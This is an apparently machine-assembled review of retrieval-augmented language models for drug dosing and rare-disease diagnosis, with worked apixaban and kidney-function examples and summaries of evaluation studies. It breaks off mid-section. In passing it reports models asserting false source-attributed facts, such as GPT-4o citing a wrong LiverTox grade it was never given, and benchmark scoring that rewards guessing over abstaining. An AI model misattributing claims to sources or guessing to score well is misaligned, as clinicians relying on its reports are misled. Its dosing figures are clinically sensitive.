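# Retrieval-augmented language models in medicine: drug dosing, rare-disease diagnosis and the reliability of their sources

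## What is a retrieval-augmented language model, and why give one a clinical database?

A retrieval-augmented language model is a computer program that answers a question by searching a chosen collection of documents or records and writing its answer from what it finds. In medicine, the collection may hold official drug labels, a dosing reference or a register of rare diseases. Engineers call the method retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) and the collection a knowledge base. Such a model is also called a grounded system, because its answers rest on documents that a reader can open.

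### How a language model gets a dose wrong

A language model is a program that has learned, from a very large amount of text, to predict the next word. It answers a question by repeatedly picking a likely next word and adding it to the text until the answer ends. Most current models are Transformers, which weigh each word of a text against all the others. Nakamura, Uchida and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI in Medicine and Healthcare*, compare this to a clinician reading a chart, who connects a fever with a raised white cell count and passes over a recent trip. The model does not look up a dose while generating an answer. What it has learned about a drug is stored in its parameters, the billions of numbers adjusted during training, and an answer based on those alone is called closed-book.

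For a clot in a deep vein, the US label dose of enoxaparin, an injected blood thinner, is 1 mg per kilogram of body weight every 12 hours, but only once a day if the patient's creatinine clearance (an estimate of how fast the kidneys clear the blood) is below 30 mL per minute. A model that writes "every 12 hours" for a patient below that threshold doubles the daily dose in an ordinary sentence, of a kind that is probably common in its training text. Nakamura and colleagues warn that fluent AI-written notes make the clinicians who check them less vigilant, so they miss errors such as mg for g.

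The usual word for a fluent statement that is false or has no support is hallucination. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, explain it statistically. Any model that generates text can double as a classifier: call a statement valid if the model gives it a probability above some threshold, and invalid otherwise. The mistakes of that classifier put a floor under the mistakes of the generator, roughly

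$$\text{generative error rate} \gtrsim 2 \times \text{misclassification rate}.$$

Spelling follows patterns, so both the classifier and the generator do well on it. Birthdays don't, so if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a model that has finished only its first stage of training should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Later training could teach the model to abstain instead of guessing, but Kalai and colleagues point out that most tests give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so developers who optimise for test scores end up rewarding guesses.

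Their examples are birthdays and dissertation titles, so the 20% is not an estimate for drugs. But the dose adjustment for poor kidney function is similar to a birthday when the drug is rarely used, because only a few documents give the number and a reader who has not seen it cannot easily work it out from other drugs.

### From question to cited answer

Miao, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Large Language Model Applications in the Medical and Nursing Domains*, credit Lewis and colleagues with proposing retrieval-augmented generation as a remedy. Most of the work happens before anyone asks a question. Software first cuts each document into short passages that it can search for and pass to the model separately. *Evaluating Retrieval Augmented Generation-enhanced Large Language Models for Question Answering* used two German guidelines, on stroke and on narrowed neck arteries, cut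 into 770 passages of at most 1,024 characters. Jamil, Kavak and colleagues (2026), in *Design and Evaluation of a Source-Grounded Medical LLM for Clinical Decision Support*, cut 22,135 Turkish hospital articles into 206,166 passages.

Where a document is cut into passages matters. If a cut separates "every 12 hours" from the sentence about kidney failure, the search can return half a dosing rule that looks complete. Sultana, Moosa and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Study of Retrieval Pipeline Design for Retrieval-Augmented Medical Question Answering*, kept every passage inside one textbook section and never let it end mid-sentence. When they cut at a fixed length instead, retrieval did about as well as no retrieval. Passages can also overlap. The oncology system in *Development and validation of an autonomous artificial intelligence agent for clinical decision-making* stores its guidelines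 in pieces of 128, 256 and 512 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Neighbouring pieces share 50 tokens, so a sentence near a boundary is more likely to stay whole.

Next, a second model, the embedding model, converts each passage into a vector, a long list of numbers that places texts of similar meaning near one another. The system in *Unlocking electronic health records* uses 1,536 numbers per passage. When a question arrives, the same embedding model converts it too, and the software compares the question's vector *A* with each passage's vector *B* by cosine similarity:

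$$\cos(A,B)=\frac{A\cdot B}{\lVert A\rVert\,\lVert B\rVert}$$

The top of the fraction multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products. Dividing by the bottom removes the effect of the vectors' lengths, so the score depends only on their directions. With two numbers instead of 1,536, a question at (0.8, 0.6) and a passage at (0.6, 0.8) score 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96, while a passage at (−0.6, 0.8) scores 0. In a large collection, the software usually uses an index to find approximately the closest vectors without comparing the question with every passage.

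Vector search handles paraphrase well, so a question about a "heart attack" finds a passage on "acute myocardial infarction" even though the two terms share no words. It often does poorly with near-opposites that appear in the same contexts. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in Biomedicine* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of hypoglycemia (low blood sugar) and hyperglycemia (high blood sugar), whose vectors lie close together even though they need opposite treatment. Vector search also does poorly with exact codes such as E11.9, a billing code for type 2 diabetes.

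Keyword search has the opposite strengths to vector search, so many medical systems run both. The standard keyword method, BM25, scores a passage by which of the question's words it contains, with more credit for rarer words. Some systems combine the two scores in a weighted sum; *BLUEmed* (2026), a system for finding errors in clinical notes, gives vector similarity a weight of 0.5 and keyword matching 0.3. Sultana and colleagues used reciprocal rank fusion, which ignores the raw scores and gives a passage 1/(*k* + *r*) points for rank *r* in each list, where *k* is a constant, often 60. With *k* = 60, a passage ranked third in both lists (2/63) beats one ranked first in one list and missing from the other (1/61). Whether adding keyword search helps depends on the questions. On the medical licensing exam questions that Sultana and colleagues used, the combination did no better than vector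 search alone, but such questions seldom depend on an exact code or a drug's strength.

The question often needs to be rewritten before the search. A clinical note covers many things, so *BLUEmed* has a language model break each note into three to five narrower queries. Sultana and colleagues had a language model condense a patient story into a search phrase of no more than 12 words. A long account of a boy who wheezes in his mother's garden, for example, became a string of textbook terms about allergic asthma and pollen. They searched with both the phrase and the original question.

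A slower model, called a reranker, then reorders the search results. It reads the question and each passage together, whereas the embedding model summarised them separately. Sultana and colleagues retrieved up to 150 candidate passages and kept six, totalling at most 1,200 tokens, because they had seen much longer extracts make the answers less accurate.

Finally the software places the surviving passages in front of the language model along with the question, typically with an instruction to answer from them and to cite them. He and colleagues write the whole procedure as

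$$P(y\mid x)=\sum_{z\in Z}P(z\mid x)\,P(y\mid x,z),$$

where *x* is the question, *y* the answer and *Z* the set of retrieved passages. The first factor is the chance that the search picks passage *z*, and the second is the chance that the model writes *y* after reading it. Simple systems never compute the sum. They paste in the top few passages and treat the ranking as correct. If the search returns guidance on viral pneumonia for a question about bacterial pneumonia, the model can write a fluent, cited and wrong treatment plan from it. The citation is a pointer to a passage, and nothing in the basic procedure checks that the sentence in front of it agrees with that passage.

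### Prose, databases and agents

Miao and colleagues reviewed 67 medical and nursing systems published up to May 2025. Of these, 36 searched text roughly as just described. Another 17 used a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as links between items, such as a drug and a disease it treats, or a disease and one of its signs.

Software queries a graph or a table by turning the question into a request for a particular field (drug: enoxaparin; indication: deep vein thrombosis; kidney function: severe impairment), and it gets back the matching record or nothing. A plain vector search of prose always returns something, because some passage is always the nearest one. A structured query works only if somebody has already put the fact into the right field and the request uses a form of the drug's name that the database recognises. The system in *Unlocking electronic health records* combines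 the two approaches by keeping patients' records as a graph and storing the vectors of their free-text notes in the same database. HLTH's *Wolters Kluwer Health Pushes Deeper Into Agentic AI To Tackle Medication Workflows* (2026) describes a commercial version of the structured approach, a server that connects outside AI programs directly to Medi-Span, a drug database that hospitals, pharmacies and insurers already use.

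An agent is a language model that chooses its own next step. It may search, read the results, search again with better terms, call a calculator, and stop when it has enough information. Six of the 67 systems worked this way. He and colleagues give response times of under 2 seconds for a single search and answer, 2 to 5 seconds for a system with reranking, and more than 10 seconds for an agent. They also list endless loops as one way an agent can fail. They recommend agents for rare-disease diagnosis, where a doctor has time to wait.

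### The clinical sources and their keepers

A retrieval-augmented model can only be as good as the collection it searches, and collections differ greatly in who writes them and why.

| Source | Keeper | What it records |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FDA drug labels | The manufacturer writes the label and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it | Approved uses, doses, warnings and contraindications (conditions in which a drug must not be given) |
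| openFDA | FDA | Labels, side-effect reports and recalls, in a form that software can query |
| Drug compendia | Companies: Wolters Kluwer for Lexidrug, Merative for Micromedex | Edited doses, including uses outside the label, and interactions |
| National formularies, such as the British National Formulary | For the British one, BMJ Group and Pharmaceutical Press | Doses, cautions and prices for one country's prescribers |
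| LiverTox | US National Institutes of Health | Liver injury from drugs, with a likelihood grade from A (well established) to E (unlikely) |
| Clinical guidelines | Medical societies and public bodies | Recommended care for a condition |
| PubMed | US National Library of Medicine | Citations and abstracts of biomedical papers |
| Orphanet | Inserm, the French health research institute, with partners abroad | Names, codes, prevalence and genes of rare diseases |
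| OMIM (Online Mendelian Inheritance in Man) | Johns Hopkins University | Human genes and genetic diseases |
| Human Phenotype Ontology (HPO) | An international research consortium, the Monarch Initiative | Standard terms for signs and symptoms, linked to diseases |
| ClinVar | US National Library of Medicine | Genetic variants, and laboratories' judgments of whether they cause disease |

A drug's label is the legal text, but it may not cover a use that is common in practice. Compendia fill such gaps, though they are commercial products that developers must license. PubMed is free and enormous but holds mostly abstracts, and a dose adjustment is more likely to appear in the body of the full paper. The FDA tells users not to rely on its openFDA data for decisions about medical care.

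The rare-disease sources work best together. In *One Score, Two Decisions*, Jiang, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested diagnostic systems on 2,000 records from a public collection of 10,374 real patients. Each record lists the patient's findings as HPO terms and the confirmed diagnosis as an OMIM entry. The researchers used Orphanet to sort the cases by disease rarity. Their own search program compares a patient's terms with the stored profiles of 8,553 OMIM diseases.

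### What developers expect to gain

The reason given most often is to keep the model's information current. A model's parameters stop changing when training ends, but drug labels and guidelines continue to change. He and colleagues stress that a grounded system can take in new evidence without expensive retraining. Someone still has to fetch and index each new version.

Developers also want answers that a reader can check. *OpenEvidence* (Philip and Kurian, 2026), a review in a medical librarians' journal, praises the clinical search service OpenEvidence for this reason, because its answers link to their citations. The review also judges the service better than ChatGPT, but this is weak evidence because it rests on only "a few" questions. A JAMA editorial, as summarised in the French-language commentary *OpenEvidence* (2026), cautions that a reference does not guarantee that the system has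 interpreted the source correctly or that the source applies to the patient.

The third expected gain is coverage of facts that training text rarely mentions, which also has theoretical support. Kalai and Vempala, in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), which first linked hallucination to facts seen only once, conclude that consulting a fact database while answering is a justified remedy, even if the database contains nothing beyond the training text. A model may be unable to reproduce a fact it saw once in training, whereas a database returns it every time.

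A grounded answer can still be wrong. Jamil and colleagues, who built such a system, note that the retrieved passages may be incomplete or irrelevant and that the model may fail to use good ones. Published prose also tends to cover a drug's benefits more fully than its safety limits.

### Why doses and rare diseases are the natural tests

Drug doses are a good test because authoritative references give the correct number, so a grader can mark an answer right or wrong. They also matter in daily practice. Wolters Kluwer (2025), which publishes the clinical reference UpToDate, reports that 30% of the questions clinicians bring to it concern drugs. According to the company's page *AI-powered drug dosing requires trust, integration, and innovation* (2026), medication harms one patient in 30 and accounts for half of all avoidable harm in health care.

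Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine* describes an analysis, published in JAMA in October 2026, of 270 million queries that US clinicians put to OpenEvidence. Only 13.9% of the queries were about diagnosis, and the French commentary puts treatment at 33.1%. According to the commentary, most published evaluations concern diagnosis and exam questions, so the reliability of these tools on treatments and doses is largely unknown. Also according to the commentary, three of the study's authors work for OpenEvidence and the JAMA Network licenses content to the service. These ties are a reason for some caution about the usage figures. The study did not try to measure whether the answers were right.

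Rare diseases test how far a model's knowledge extends. More than 6,000 rare diseases affect an estimated 300 million people, but many occur in fewer than one person in a million. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Rare Disease Named Entity Recognition* (2025) therefore argues that language models have probably seen too little about the rarest. The survey *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) cites a study in which open-source models missed about 60% of patients' rare diseases even when the prompt included the relevant signs. Jiang and colleagues found that small open models, working without outside sources, ranked the right disease first in about 40% of the less rare cases and at most 4.6% of the ultra-rare ones. The largest models they tried did several times better on the ultra-rare cases but still missed most of them.

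A shortage of training text may not fully explain the gap. When Jiang and colleagues compared diseases that appear equally often in text, the gap barely shrank, although they had too few matched pairs to settle the question. Either way, specialists have already compiled the facts about these diseases in Orphanet, OMIM and the HPO, where a grounded system can look them up.

### Two systems that clinicians use

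UpToDate Expert AI, which Wolters Kluwer introduced in September 2025, answers questions using the company's own reference work. Southwick (2025), in *Bringing AI to UpToDate*, reports that this work has 7,600 expert contributors. In November 2025 the company announced that it was adding about 3,000 drug topics from Lexidrug, and Wolters Kluwer (2026) reports that US clinicians can now get dosing guidance that shows the reasoning and the assumptions about the patient. A doctor quoted in the announcement says that he can change those assumptions. The company counts about 2,500 US hospitals and health systems as users, and says that the system makes clear when the evidence is too limited for a recommendation.

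OpenEvidence draws on a wider range of sources. Its *Why Was This Source Cited?* lists research papers, clinical guidelines, regulatory documents and reference materials among them, and explains the citation labels "Highly Relevant", "Top Journal" and "New Research". In *OpenEvidence at ISMPP Annual*, Nobes, Sanders and colleagues name content partners including the New England Journal of Medicine, the JAMA Network, the Cochrane reviews and the US cancer guidelines of the National Comprehensive Cancer Network. They also ask how representative its summaries can be without access to every journal. Advertising and venture capital fund the service, which is free to registered US health professionals. Its monthly users rose from 355 in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026.

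Since December 2026 OpenEvidence has offered every US health system a version that can also draw on the patient's own record. According to the company, over 60% of queries at Cedars-Sinai, a Los Angeles hospital group, used patient records six months after the launch there (Pennic, 2026, *OpenEvidence Expands Enterprise Deployment and EHR Integration to Every U.S. Health System*). Doctors in the European Union and the United Kingdom have no access because the company withdrew from both in April 2026, citing uncertainty about how the EU's AI Act treats such systems.

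## How does a grounded system arrive at a drug dose?

When UpToDate Expert AI gives a dose, it also shows the assumptions about the patient on which the dose is based. Those assumptions matter as much as the source, because a system can quote a drug label accurately and still give a dose meant for a different patient.

Apixaban (brand name Eliquis), a blood thinner, is a good drug to follow, since its dosing rule is short and easy to get wrong. Take a patient who is 82, weighs 58 kg, has a blood creatinine of 1.2 mg/dL and needs apixaban to prevent strokes from atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Creatinine is a waste product of muscle that healthy kidneys remove, so a high level suggests that the kidneys work poorly. According to the FDA's *Highlights of Prescribing Information* for Eliquis, which dates from April 2025, the usual dose for atrial fibrillation is 5 mg twice a day.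 It drops to 2.5 mg twice a day for patients who meet at least two of these criteria:

- age 80 or over
- body weight 60 kg or less
- creatinine 1.5 mg/dL or more

This patient meets the criteria for age and weight, so the right dose is 2.5 mg twice a day.

To arrive at a dose, a grounded system has to extract the patient's details, identify the drug and its form, choose a source, retrieve the dosing text, apply the rule in it, do any arithmetic, and check the units and the maximum dose. Simple systems run one search and have the language model do everything else in a single pass, which makes it hard to trace a wrong dose to the step that caused it.

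### Patient, drug and source

The dose depends on the reason for the prescription as much as on the patient. The US label for apixaban recommends 2.5 mg twice a day after a hip replacement, but 10 mg twice a day for a week and then 5 mg twice a day for a new clot in a leg vein. A system that overlooks the reason can quote the label accurately and still give a dose that is wrong by a factor of four.

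Measurements are harder, because a chart often holds several values for the same measurement. *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think* (Krohn-Grimberghe, 2026) describes a note about a 51-year-old man whose creatinine was 1.0 mg/dL at a clinic visit and 2.0 in the emergency department six days later. The model used the clinic value. At his weight, that doubles the estimate of his kidney function from 30 to 61 mL per minute.

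Sometimes a question leaves out information required by the dosing rule. In *AI Chatbot Answers for Drug Dosing Adjustments According to Renal Function*, pharmacists gave chatbots only a kidney function value and each drug's name, dose and frequency, so that they could compare the answers fairly. That isn't enough to work out the dose of apixaban for atrial fibrillation. The system would have to ask for the patient's age, weight and creatinine.

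The system next identifies the product. US labels are available as structured files with separate coded fields. The file from RemedyRepack (2025), which repackages Eliquis tablets, has fields for the ingredient (apixaban), strength (5 mg), form (film-coated tablet) and route (oral). Software can match these exactly, which matters because Eliquis also comes as a 0.5 mg tablet for children, and a lost decimal point would turn 0.5 mg into 5 mg.

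The choice of source can determine the dose before any search begins. A 70-year-old man who weighs 70 kg and has a creatinine of 2.8 mg/dL clears about 24 mL per minute. He meets only one of the US criteria for a lower dose of apixaban (Eliquis), so his US dose for atrial fibrillation is 5 mg twice a day. A label that Pfizer publishes for use outside the United States gives 2.5 mg to every such patient with a clearance of 15 to 29 mL per minute. The Australian label, in MedsInfo's *Eliquis PI*, rules out the drug below 25 mL per minute. A knowledge base that mixes labels from several countries therefore needs to record the country of each one. A developer can also choose some sources in advance, for example by sending safety questions to drug labels.

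### Retrieving the whole rule

A doctor worried about an 82-year-old's kidneys will probably ask for the "renal dose" of apixaban, and a search on those words favours passages about kidneys. In the Australian label, the kidney passage begins by stating that mild or moderate impairment needs no dose adjustment. This patient's clearance is about 39 mL per minute (33 for a woman), which is moderate impairment. A system that retrieves only those lines gives 5 mg, twice the right dose, and cites the label correctly. The two-of-three rule comes a few lines later in the same section, so the answer depends on where the software split the text into passages.

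The US label can mislead in a similar way. Its kidney section repeats the two-of-three rule for atrial fibrillation, but further down, under a heading about clots in veins, it recommends no dose adjustment for patients with renal impairment. If splitting the label into passages separates that sentence from its heading, the sentence appears to cover every patient. Searching by kidney function also suits this drug poorly, because two of the three criteria don't measure it and this patient's creatinine is below the cut-off.

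A transcript in *Self-Evolving Dual-Role Deliberation for Medication Recommendation from Clinical Records* (2026) shows how a system can find the condition and later lose it. In this system, one model proposes a prescription and another criticises it. The two discuss moving a patient with a kidney filtration rate of 38 from warfarin, an older blood thinner, to apixaban 5 mg twice a day. According to an early passage, a rate of 38 requires no dose reduction unless the patient meets additional criteria, but the later rationale for the switch leaves out those criteria. The 5 mg dose is right only if the patient meets fewer than two of the label's criteria, which cannot be determined from the filtration rate alone.

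Other parts of the label can override the dosing paragraph. Some drugs, such as itraconazole (for fungal infections) and ritonavir (an antiviral), strongly block the body's removal of apixaban. Adults on 5 mg or 10 mg of apixaban twice a day should halve the dose while taking one of them, and patients already on 2.5 mg should avoid the combination. If the 82-year-old takes itraconazole, no apixaban dose is right. To detect this interaction, a system needs the patient's medication list and a second search. Because each section of a structured label has its own code, software can also fetch the full dosing section instead of only the fragment that best matches the search.

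### What happens to tables

Software that cuts documents into passages damages dosing tables more than prose. The US label lists children's doses of apixaban by body weight, with one column for days 1 to 7 and another for day 8 onwards. Once software has extracted the text from the PDF, one row reads "9 to less than 12 3 mg twice daily 1.5 mg twice daily". The headings at the top of the table, which show that the first numbers are kilograms and the two doses are for successive stages of treatment, may be in a different passage.

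Without the table's headings, "9 to less than 12" looks like an age range. A ten-year-old who weighs 32 kg should take 8 mg twice a day in the first week, but a model that reads the row as years would give 3 mg. One fix is to include the headings in every row before indexing, for example "weight 9 to less than 12 kg; days 1 to 7, 3 mg twice a day; from day 8, 1.5 mg twice a day". Another is to keep the table's structure and have software look up the row by weight.

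### Calculating kidney function

Many dosing rules depend on creatinine clearance, which clinicians usually estimate with a formula that Cockcroft and Gault published in 1976:

$$\text{clearance (mL/min)}=\frac{(140-\text{age})\times\text{weight in kg}}{72\times\text{creatinine in mg/dL}}\quad(\times\,0.85\text{ for women})$$

The factor of 0.85 for women allows for their lower muscle mass. For a 25-year-old woman who weighs 60 kg and has a creatinine of 3.0 mg/dL, the numerator is 115 × 60 = 6,900 and the denominator is 216. Dividing gives 31.9, and multiplying by 0.85 gives about 27 mL per minute.

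If she is passing no urine, her true clearance is close to zero. The formula relies on muscle releasing creatinine at a fairly steady rate, so that the blood level settles where removal matches production and can be used to estimate how fast the kidneys remove it. Therapeutic Research Center's *Calculating Renal Function in Adults* says kidney function must be stable for the formula to be accurate. When the kidneys stop suddenly, the level starts to climb, but for days it is too low to reflect the damage. If the woman's creatinine was 0.8 mg/dL when her kidneys failed, the formula would give 102 mL per minute at that moment. Mediscuss' *Kinetic GFR and Creatinine Trajectory Calculator* puts the usual rise in patients who pass no urine at 1 to 2 mg/dL a day. At 1.5 a day, the formula would still give 35 after one day and 27 after about a day and a half.

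No retrieval step catches this. The system can find the right label, use the right formula and do the sums correctly, and still choose a dose for kidneys working at about a quarter of their normal capacity. To notice the problem, it needs her urine output or earlier creatinine values, and a reason to look at them. *User Beware* (Hambrick, Dubinsky and colleagues, 2026), a case series, found language models inaccurate and inconsistent at individual dosing for patients with kidney impairment.

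Even when creatinine is stable, someone has to choose which weight to use in the formula. Therapeutic Research Center notes that there is no consensus for obese patients, though clinicians conventionally use an adjusted weight, the ideal weight plus 40% of the excess. For a 60-year-old man who is 170 cm tall, weighs 100 kg and has a creatinine of 2.5 mg/dL, the estimated creatinine clearance is 44 mL per minute using his actual weight, 35 using his adjusted weight and 29 using his ideal weight of about 66 kg. The choice can affect his dosing schedule for a drug such as enoxaparin, which changes at 30 mL per minute.

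The kidney value in a chart may also be a different quantity from the one needed for dosing. Laboratories commonly report an estimated filtration rate (eGFR) scaled to a standard body surface area of 1.73 square metres. The National Kidney Foundation's *Cockcroft-Gault Equation for Estimating Creatinine Clearance* advises undoing that scaling before dosing, by dividing the value by 1.73 and multiplying by the patient's surface area. For a small woman with a surface area of 1.4 square metres, a reported eGFR of 38 becomes 31.

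Units also cause errors, since many countries report creatinine in micromoles per litre. KDIGO (2017), an international kidney guideline body, gives the conversion (1 mg/dL is 88.4 µmol/L) and a version of the formula with 0.82 in place of 72. Entering 3.0 mg/dL into that version without converting it gives the 25-year-old woman a clearance of nearly 2,400 mL per minute, which any plausibility check would reject. Such a check would miss a unit error in the apixaban rule, because both possible doses are ordinary ones. An 82-year-old who weighs 70 kg and has a creatinine of 106 µmol/L (1.2 mg/dL) meets only the age criterion and should take 5 mg. Software that compares 106 with the cut-off of 1.5 mg/dL finds a second criterion and gives 2.5 mg.

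### Calculators and coded rules

Language models make small arithmetic errors because they predict likely digits. In Krohn-Grimberghe's study, one model computed 0.9938 to the power of 53 as 0.7246 instead of 0.7192. Forgetting the formula was a bigger problem. The study used MedCalc-Bench, which has 1,100 patient notes and 55 medical calculators. When Krohn-Grimberghe added the calculator's specification to the prompt, a mid-range model, GLM-4.6V, rose from 51.9% correct to 81.5%. Another, GLM-4.7, tested on a quarter of the notes, rose from 36.0% to 85.5%. A stronger model with search and other tools, GPT-5.2-Thinking, then solved 140 of the 198 notes that GLM-4.6V still got wrong in its best run. Krohn-Grimberghe estimates that formula recall accounts for about 30 percentage points of the test's difficulty, and reading the right values from the note for only 3 to 5.

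These results favour having the model read the note and ordinary code do the arithmetic. The code also needs checking, since Krohn-Grimberghe found more than 20 errors in the benchmark's own calculators. One used a factor of 0.13 to convert fentanyl patches to their morphine equivalent, while current US guidance gives 2.4. The system also needs the right calculator for each case. Wan, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Humans and Large Language Models in Clinical Decision Support*, tested how well models choose one. On 100 questions, the best model, OpenAI's o1, chose correctly 66.0% of the time, compared with 79.5% for two human annotators. Newer models would probably do better.

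*Large Language Model–Based Clinical Decision Support for Antibiotic Selection and Dose Recommendation* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a middle course between free prose and code, used for pneumonia patients in two Beijing hospitals. The system retrieves the five most similar past patients and their antibiotics. It also searches a knowledge graph built from treatment guidelines, with links such as "dose_adjustment_for" and "contraindicated_in". The software then adds rules written by physicians to the prompt, covering matters such as kidney function and forbidden combinations. Because the model still writes the dose itself, nothing forces it to follow these rules.

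The researchers compared the output with regimens that two respiratory physicians had settled on, after converting doses to common units and allowing a 5% difference. They used the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls for both missing and superfluous drugs. With the best model, the system scored 0.81 on the choice of drug and 0.75 on drug and dose together in 70 patients at the first hospital. In 98 patients at the second, it scored 0.86 and 0.85. Most of the disagreement was about which antibiotic to give. Dosing may have been easier at the second hospital, where fewer patients had liver or kidney problems (22% against 39%) and most prescriptions were for a single class of antibiotic.

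The last step is to check the dose. A ceiling of 10 mg twice a day, the largest adult dose on the US apixaban label, would stop a tenfold error such as 50 mg. It would still pass 5 mg for the 82-year-old, because that is a normal dose for most people. Catching that error requires running the two-of-three rule again, independently, on the patient's own numbers, which takes a few lines of code. Comparing the answer's wording with a reference is no substitute. *Using Large Language Models and Knowledge Graphs to Improve Medical Drug Prescription* (Nene, 2025) describes a dosing chatbot built on Kenya's national formulary and scored by word overlap. By that measure, "apixaban 5 mg twice daily" matches "apixaban 2.5 mg twice daily" in four words out of five.

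### A system for liver injury from drugs

Two published systems identify a drug and retrieve its text, but neither calculates a dose. In *Development of retrieval-augmented generation–based large language model for drug-induced liver injury*, Rao, Cholankeril and colleagues (2026) built one on LiverTox. They split its 1,343 drug entries into 8,759 passages of about 1,500 characters, respecting paragraph boundaries, and tagged each passage with its drug and section.

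When a question contains a drug's name, the software searches only that drug's entry, so a passage about a similar drug can't outrank the correct one. It then ranks the passages by a weighted score that combines cosine similarity with bonuses for relevance to the drug and for the more clinically useful sections. The top five go to the language model, which cites the sections it used.

Three liver specialists graded answers to 25 questions on a scale of 1 to 5, without knowing which model had written each one. GPT-4o averaged 4.47 with retrieval and 3.67 alone. When told to use only the LiverTox database but given no passages, it averaged 3.47, which was not significantly different from GPT-4o alone. With this instruction, it stated that "according to the LiverTox database" duloxetine, an antidepressant, has a likelihood grade of C for liver injury, but the real grade is B. GPT-4o alone described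 the liver injury from ketoconazole, an antifungal, as dependent on the dose, whereas LiverTox classes it as unpredictable. Rao and colleagues point out that such an answer could lead a doctor to lower the dose of a drug that the patient should stop taking.

The researchers found no hallucinations in 100 answers from four models with retrieval, but the test was fairly favourable to the system. They counted any statement absent from LiverTox as a hallucination, even a true one, which favours models that read only LiverTox. They chose drugs with long entries, used generic names throughout and included no patient cases. The search found relevant passages for all 25 questions, but it might not have done so with brand names.

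### A system for forbidden drugs

Bang, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval Augmented Large Language Model System for Comprehensive Drug Contraindications*, used product names in their questions. The questions are in Korean and worded as a patient might ask them, such as whether a pregnant woman can take a particular tablet. The answers come from South Korea's Drug Utilization Review, official data on drugs that doctors should not give to certain age groups, to pregnant women or together with certain other drugs.

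Each passage holds one restriction, so dividing the text into passages never splits a rule. The software combines vector and keyword search and reranks the results. GPT-4o mini then answers from the best passages. Bang and colleagues tested the system on 100 questions of each kind, half of them about forbidden drugs or drug pairs.

| Kind of question | GPT-4o mini alone | With retrieval | Forbidden cases that the grounded system called safe |
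| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pregnancy | 52% | 94% | 5 of 50 |
| Children | 50% | 92% | 6 of 50 |
| Two drugs together | 51% | 79% | 21 of 50 |

The paper's abstract gives different figures, including 89% for drug pairs, but its breakdown of individual answers supports 79%.

The type of error also changed. GPT-4o mini alone had F1 scores of 0.67 to 0.68, about what a program would get by calling every drug forbidden. The grounded system mostly erred by calling forbidden drugs safe. Its knowledge base contains only prohibitions, so when the search misses the relevant entry, the model finds nothing against the drug.

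Drug pairs are harder to find because the right entry has to match both drugs, and an entry that pairs one of them with a different drug looks very similar. Bang and colleagues turned the rows of the official tables into text. Software could instead convert both product names to ingredients and look up the pair directly. Bang and colleagues plan to add a knowledge graph to help with complex and rare interactions.

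## How often are the doses right?

Published accuracy figures for doses from AI tools range from about 6% to 95%. The figure depends on the tool, the difficulty of the question and, more than one might expect, who wrote the answer key. Some questions can be answered directly from the drug label. Others require the system to apply a rule to a particular patient, as with apixaban. The hardest concern patients such as a toddler on continuous dialysis, for whom even specialists have to work out a dose from a few small studies.

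### Looking up a stated dose

Pharmacy Times' *AI and Drug Information* (2026) summarises a test by Surbaugh and Moeller of ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot Chat, Perplexity and OpenEvidence. The questions were about long-acting antipsychotics, which are injected every few weeks or months in place of daily tablets. They covered how to start the drug and what to do when a patient had missed an injection. OpenEvidence answered 95% of the questions correctly and ChatGPT 40%.

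OpenEvidence got only one answer wrong, which implies the test had about 20 questions. With so few, its true accuracy on such questions could be from about 75% to just under 100%, and ChatGPT's from about 20% to 60%. These ranges don't overlap, so the gap between the two tools is probably real.

Most of the errors in this fairly easy test came in the missed-dose questions. A starting dose can simply be looked up, but the right response to a missed injection usually depends on how many weeks have passed and how far the patient had got in treatment, so the tools had to apply a rule as well as find it.

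Perplexity, like OpenEvidence, searches for sources and cites them. ChatGPT and Copilot can also search the web but don't always. Surbaugh and Moeller compared whole products, so their result can't separate the effect of retrieval from that of the underlying model or the documents each product searches.

Ipema and colleagues took 30 drug-information questions that specialist pharmacists had already answered and put them to OpenEvidence, ChatGPT and three other chatbots built for health care (Clair, Glass and DougallGPT). Three pharmacists independently graded every answer on a 25-point scale that rewards complete, relevant and well-supported content and penalises false information. OpenEvidence averaged 17.82 and ChatGPT 15.72. The other three medical chatbots scored lower than ChatGPT, so a chatbot built for medicine does not necessarily give better answers about drugs. The specialist pharmacists'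 answers scored significantly higher than those of all five chatbots.

An answer can be correct and still lose points for being incomplete, so a score of 17.82 out of 25 doesn't mean that 71% of the answers were right. The questions covered drug information generally, not only doses. They had been sent to a specialist service, so they were probably harder than those a doctor can answer with a quick search.

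Pharmacy Times' writers searched PubMed in July 2026 and found only these two studies on the accuracy of OpenEvidence's drug information. Others have appeared since, including one reported in the UW–Madison School of Pharmacy's *UW Researchers Flag Errors in Popular AI Clinical Tool* (2026), which mentions a dangerously high dose.

### Applying a rule to a patient

The rules for over-the-counter painkillers are about as simple as dosing rules get. An adult taking 500 mg caplets of Tylenol (acetaminophen, also called paracetamol) may take two every six hours and no more than six in 24 hours. *Can I Take Another Dose?* (Kousar, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models can apply such rules to everyday questions about acetaminophen and ibuprofen. Its benchmark, DoseBench, has 230 questions, most of them from Reddit. Two people labelled each question "yes", "no" or "ambiguous"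 according to the US drug labels, and they agreed on 222. An example of an ambiguous question is whether someone can take another 500 mg because the first 500 mg didn't work. The answer depends on when the person took the first dose, which the question leaves out.

Eight models answered every question five times without retrieval, and Kousar and colleagues scored each model's most common answer. Accuracy ranged from 44.8% to 62.2%, while always answering "no" would have scored 49.6%. The models approved between 14.0% and 60.5% of the doses that the labels forbid. GPT-4o-mini approved taking 2,000 mg of paracetamol twice a day. The total equals a general daily maximum of 4,000 mg, but each dose is double the single-dose limit of 1,000 mg.

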